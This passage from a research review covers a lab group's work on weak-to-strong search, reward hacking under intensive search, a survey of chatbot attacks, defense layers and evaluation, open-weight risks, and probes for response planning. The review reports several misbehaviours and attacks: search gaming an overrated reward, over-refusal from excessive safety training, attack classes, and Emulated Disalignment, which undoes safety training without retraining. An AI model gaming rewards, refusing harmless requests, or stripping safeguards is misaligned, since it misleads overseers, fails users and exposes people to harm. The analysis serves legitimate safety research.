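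The implicit reward looks weaker in the Tulu column than it is, because the trained value function there learned from a separate, high-ranking reward model. In the Ultra set, both kinds of guidance came from Llama-2-7b and the same preference data, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1. The trained function still ranked chunks better for all four large models in the study, with both sets of guides. Combining the two didn't always help, since the trained function alone did slightly better than the combination for Mistral-7B.

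The order reversed when the methods adjusted single tokens. Letting the trained function adjust tokens barely helped the Llama models and badly damaged Mistral-7B's answers. Liu and colleagues say they have no theory that explains the difference. One possible reason is that adjusting a token uses a single log-ratio, while scoring a long partial answer adds up hundreds of log-ratios and their errors.

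Emulated fine-tuning runs both small models at every token. Chunk ranking runs them only at the end of each chunk, and it added little delay in a timing test on Llama-2-70b-chat. Liu and colleagues conclude that chunk-level search alone may be more efficient in practice. But the search still adds computation to every answer, while tuning is done only once. With W = K = 2, the large model generates about four times as many tokens, in parallel.

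### How well can a partial answer be scored?

Several later papers criticize using rewards for complete answers to score partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give partial ones arbitrary scores. An optimal tuned model avoids this problem because the probabilities of complete answers determine the probability of every partial answer, but a model trained on a limited set of answers avoids it only partly.

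*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in trained reward models. Given only the first five tokens of two answers, the models scored the opening of the better answer higher 57% of the time, rising to 60% with 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. But the openings of good and bad answers are often much alike, and strong language models standing in for human judges chose the opening of the better answer less than 45% of the time at five tokens. On the math problems of GSM8K, chunk-level beam search with a trained reward model reached 65.5% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.5% for best-of-16.

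Another objection concerns how to define the value of an opening. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one opening leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to 4. A value function that predicts the average reward scores the first opening 0 and the second 4, so it prefers the second and gives up the best answer. At β = 1, V\* would prefer the first opening, which it values at about 5.3. The trained function in Integrated Value Guidance learns such averages, yet it ranked chunks better than the implicit reward did. Apparently, the errors of real small models mattered more than the theoretical advantage of V\*. An average may also be the more realistic forecast when the large model has only a few chances to find the good ending.

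Some of those errors may come from wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit ones depended more on the particular tokens in an answer, and they usually did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers. On math and code, which were outside the training data, they did as well or better. The tests used complete answers, but the weakness matters for weak-to-strong search because the large model may express a good idea in words that the small pair rarely saw in training.

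Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, tested chunk-level beam search on eight large models, using a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models as guides and two reward models to score the results. Beam search did worse than no guidance in five of the 16 comparisons. Their own method uses the same small pair but can return to partial responses it has set aside, as Go-playing programs return to earlier moves. It beat the unguided model in all 16 comparisons and beam search in 12. The small pair's scores were therefore useful, and beam search did poorly partly because it permanently discards candidates after one low score. The untuned guide was a raw pretrained model, which Zhou and colleagues had left as an open question. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) instead varies the number of candidates from one block of text to the next while keeping the total computation fixed.

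### Searching too hard

Because the search favors high-scoring candidates, sampling more of them makes it more likely to pick one that the guide overrates. This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking. Zhou and colleagues warn that it can happen with many candidates or very short chunks, but their main experiments used at most 16 candidates per round.

The problem is well established for best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as the search intensifies. The closest evidence for beam search comes from *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which applies it to a token-level reward. Scores dropped quickly as the number of beams increased, until the researchers added a threshold based on the model's uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026)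 penalizes unfamiliar answers in best-of-n, and in its experiments quality kept improving as the number of samples grew. Anyone using weak-to-strong search would need a similar safeguard, or at least an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop.

### Is this weak-to-strong generalization?

Zhou and colleagues call their method an instance of weak-to-strong generalization. The term comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which starts from the problem that people will one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. As an analogy, the researchers had a small model label data and then trained a large one on those labels. The usual measure of success, as *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) defines it, is

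performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(strong ceiling − weak),

where the ceiling is what the strong model can achieve with good supervision. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra loss term, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. But Burns et al. (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, warn that simple training on weak labels fell far short of GPT-4's full abilities.

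Weak-to-strong search does not train the large model. The large model proposes text, and two small models, which are weaker writers, judge it. A weak writer can plausibly still be a good judge. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce any correct routes itself.

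But the guide first needs training data that identifies the better answers. In the summarization experiment, the labels came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of the GPT-2 guide. The Zephyr and Tulu guides also relied on existing preference data. The method is useful for applying known preferences to a model that is too large or too closed to tune, but it doesn't supply labels for answers that nobody can evaluate.

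Reviews of the field do little to settle the classification. The *Weak-to-strong generalization* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) describes the area as using weaker models to supervise stronger ones or give them feedback, which is broad enough to include weak-to-strong search. The method isn't among the four papers the entry lists, but a 2025 review might have left it out only because it dates from 2024.

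A closer test of the supervision problem would be to tune the small pair only on questions its labelers could judge, then use it to steer the large model on harder questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues left open whether their method helps at all on tasks with correct answers.

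## Conversation safety, open weights and the group's later work

MODPO and weak-to-strong search treat safety as one preference among several. In early 2024 the group also reviewed research specifically on chatbot safety in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), with Yang as corresponding author. The review defines conversation safety as keeping harmful information out of a model's responses.

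They divide the field into attacks, defenses and evaluations, and sort attacks into four classes. Red-team, template-based and neural prompt-to-prompt attacks all work through the prompt, while training-time attacks change the model's weights.

### Three layers of defense

The innermost layer of defense is safety training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of safe answers, or on preference data that rank answers by safety. RLHF, DPO and MODPO all belong to this layer. A model trained this way can refuse harmful requests that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is less reliable when a request is unlike anything in the training data. Too much safety training makes the model refuse harmless questions. Dong and colleagues also cite several studies in which later fine-tuning on a small amount of data weakened the protection.

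The middle layer guides the model while it generates. Usually the guidance is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The prompt can include examples of safe replies or instructions for the model to check its own answers. Another method, RAIN, looks ahead at possible continuations, scores their safety and adjusts the probabilities of the next tokens. Weak-to-strong search, which appeared three months after the survey, would fit in this layer too. Operators can change the guidance without retraining. But a system prompt mostly draws on abilities the model already has, so it helps little when the model doesn't recognize a request as harmful.

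Filters form the outermost layer and inspect the user's message, the model's answer or both. Some apply simple rules. For example, a perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, so it catches the gibberish that some automated attacks produce but not a harmful request in ordinary English. Other filters reword the prompt to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Model-based filters use a trained classifier or a prompted language model to judge what a text means. They can catch fluent harmful requests, but they also miss some harmful text and, especially when strict, block harmless conversations. Filtering the output has the advantage of checking the answer itself, however the user phrased the question.

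### Measuring safety

Researchers test a defense by giving the model harmful requests from a dataset, sometimes combined with an attack, and checking its answers. Dong and colleagues list 13 public datasets, ranging from 817 items in TruthfulQA to 137,405 in ToxiGen. Twelve cover toxicity, a broad heading that includes hacking and crime, but only three cover misinformation and two cover privacy. Three contain multi-turn dialogues, and two include Chinese.

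The main metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful content. It depends heavily on how the answers are judged. A common automatic method looks for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. If a model gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 70 in standard words, dodges 20 with vague remarks and answers 10, this method gives a success rate of 30%, while a careful reader would say 10%. Researchers therefore often use GPT-4 or a trained classifier as the judge, but different GPT versions and evaluation prompts can give different results. Dong and colleagues name the lack of a common standard as one of the field's open problems.

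The attack success rate also ignores false refusals, so the number means little without a measure of helpfulness beside it.

The part on evaluation has dated most visibly. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* described growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, beyond the older concerns of toxicity, bias and content security. One of its examples is SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The report also covers attacks on agents, models that use tools or browse the web. An agent's actions can do damage even if nothing it writes is harmful, and a survey of conversation safety doesn't address that.

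### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the system prompt and the filters, which leaves safety training as the only one of the three layers still in place. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that people can undo the safety training of open-weight models without retraining them. They conclude that open access to language models needs to be reassessed, even for models that have had safety training. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

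The finding is a strong reason not to count safety training as a barrier against a determined user, so a cautious developer would assess an open-weight model as if it had none. Whether a particular model should be open also depends on how much harm it could do without safety training, and how much of that harm people could already do with public models and information. The added harm may be small for a weak model, but it grows as models become more capable.

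The case for open release is also substantial. People can run open models on their own computers without sending private data to a company, and can adapt them to languages and uses the developer neglected. Outside researchers can study them, and much of the group's work relied on such access. Weak-to-strong search used public models as guides, and the group's later study of planning needed access to internal states that commercial interfaces usually hide. Other researchers could check that study because they had one of the same models.

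Dong and colleagues point out that attackers can also target closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. But a company can monitor how customers use its service and shut it down, while nobody can recall published weights.

This limits the safeguards available for open models. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover, or test a model with its safety training removed before deciding whether to publish it. They can also release a model in stages, which leaves time to find problems before the weights are public. In September 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Later that month it published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and wrote in the headline that the country was open-sourcing its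 best ones. In October it wrote that China's new export controls on AI were not the end of open weights. So the reassessment that Zhou and colleagues asked for has begun, but it has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing strong models.

### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

The group later also studied the inner workings of models. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden representations. The model uses the representations at the end of the prompt to choose the first word of its answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether these representations also contain information about the rest of the answer.

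To find out, they trained probes, which are small neural networks, to predict six properties of the upcoming answer from a hidden representation.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a math solution | GSM8K, MATH |
| Character choice | Which of four animals enters a story | TinyStories, ROCStories |
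| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model picks | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Answer confidence | Whether the model's answer is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model judges a statement correctly | CREAK, FEVER |

A probe could succeed without detecting any planning. For example, if a model is about to answer a yes-or-no question in French, its first token may show that the answer will be "oui" or "non" rather than "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues therefore asked the models to explain their reasoning before choosing an option, and dropped stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

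They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had a single answer to predict. For length and reasoning steps, the table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the predicted order of the answers with the real one. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

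| Model | Length, tuned | Length, base | Steps, tuned | Steps, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

When Dong and colleagues trained the length probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the correlations fell to between 0.47 and 0.64 for tuned models and between 0.23 and 0.35 for base models. They conclude that models learn to represent the structure of an answer partly through fine-tuning. The length results support this, but the results for reasoning steps are less clear, because on a new dataset the step probes did at least as well on the base models as on the tuned ones in all four pairs.

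The probes beat random guessing on the other four properties, where guessing would be right 25% of the time for animals, 20% for multiple-choice answers and 50% for the last two. This is weak evidence of planning, however, because a probe can predict wrong answers to medical questions by detecting which questions are hard. The name "answer confidence" is also a little misleading, since the label records whether the answer was correct, not how sure the model was. According to the paper's appendix, the team also enlarged its data with answers cut off partway through, which give a probe more information than the prompt alone.

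The probes predicted the responses of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models in the same family. They predicted a model's choice of animal and the correctness of its answer best near the start and end of generation. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own answer lengths and animal choices. The models did much worse than the probes, so they could not report much of the information in their hidden representations.

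### Does prediction show planning?

Dong and colleagues count successful prediction as planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) similarly defines planning as a model having decodable information about later text before generating it. This definition is easy to test but leaves open how the model works.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think this is too generous. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but continuing that sequence takes no planning. They require that a representation of the planned word cause the model both to produce that word later and to prepare a suitable context for it. For example, a model that is going to call someone "an accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, they found internal features for "accountant" that pushed the model toward "an". Switching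 such features off made the correct article less likely.

They then repeated the group's animal experiment. Their probes worked about as well as the originals on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7. Next they took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden representations at the end of the second prompt into the first. If those representations determined the animal, the first story should have featured the animal from the second. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

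The result counts against the idea that the model has settled on an animal by the last token of the prompt. It does not exclude a plan stored elsewhere, because the swap left the rest of the first prompt in place, including the story's opening sentence, and the model could still use that text to choose an animal. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both teams tested, also responded to the swap more than the others did. But the text before the animal gave little sign that the model was preparing for a particular one, since the words before "fox" in a phrase like "a small, curious fox" would suit many other animals just as well.

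The evidence for length is stronger. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, predicted answer length with linear probes, which are simpler than the group's. On math problems from GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe at the end of the prompt reduced the error to 42.3, while a prediction from the prompt's length and vocabulary alone reduced it to 50.5. About half of the probe's advantage over the median guess therefore came from surface features of the prompt, and the rest apparently came from other information. When Merzouk and colleagues shifted the model's internal state along the direction that the probe had found, the answers became longer or shorter accordingly. This is causal evidence, from one model on one dataset, that the direction affects length, though a general tendency to be wordy could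 produce the same effect without a plan for any particular answer.

Other studies suggest that planning varies with the model and the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied a stricter test to Gemma-2-2B and found that it planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others. The model also improvised on a poem for which earlier work had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* reports that, in many models, steering the internal state can change a later rhyme or the answer to a question. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites the group's paper as evidence that information compatible with planning exists. It treats whether models use that information as a separate question, which Dong and colleagues had left to future work.

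Dong and colleagues suggest that probes could warn of a likely error before the model starts to answer, or help operators allocate computing resources. A probe only has to predict well for these uses. Changing an answer by editing the plan behind it would require a causal link, and the animal experiment gives little reason to expect one at the end of the prompt for the content of answers.

### The group's place in Chinese AI safety research

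Yang's clearest contribution to the lab's wider safety strategy is the AI-45° Law, the proposal that safety should improve as fast as capability. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* page lists the position paper's four authors as Yang, Chaochao Lu, Yingchun Wang and Zhou, in that order. Zhou is a Tsinghua professor who leads the lab's Intern model teams. Lu also supervised the planning study with Yang.

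The idea has since spread beyond the group. In 2025 the lab's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI used it to guide a risk report that assesses advanced models in seven domains and sorts the results into red, yellow and green zones. Tsinghua University's partial list of the report's contributors includes Lu and Jing Shao but not Yang.

Concordia AI's 2024 report counts Shanghai AI Laboratory among 11 key safety research groups in China. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers about the safety of advanced AI. Yang is in that position on the conversation safety survey, so papers from Yang's group may have helped the lab qualify. But the listing is for the whole lab, and the lab's work that *The State of AI Safety in China* highlights came from other teams: SALAD-Bench, the FLAMES test of Chinese values and harmlessness, and a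 method that uses code to test whether safety training generalizes.
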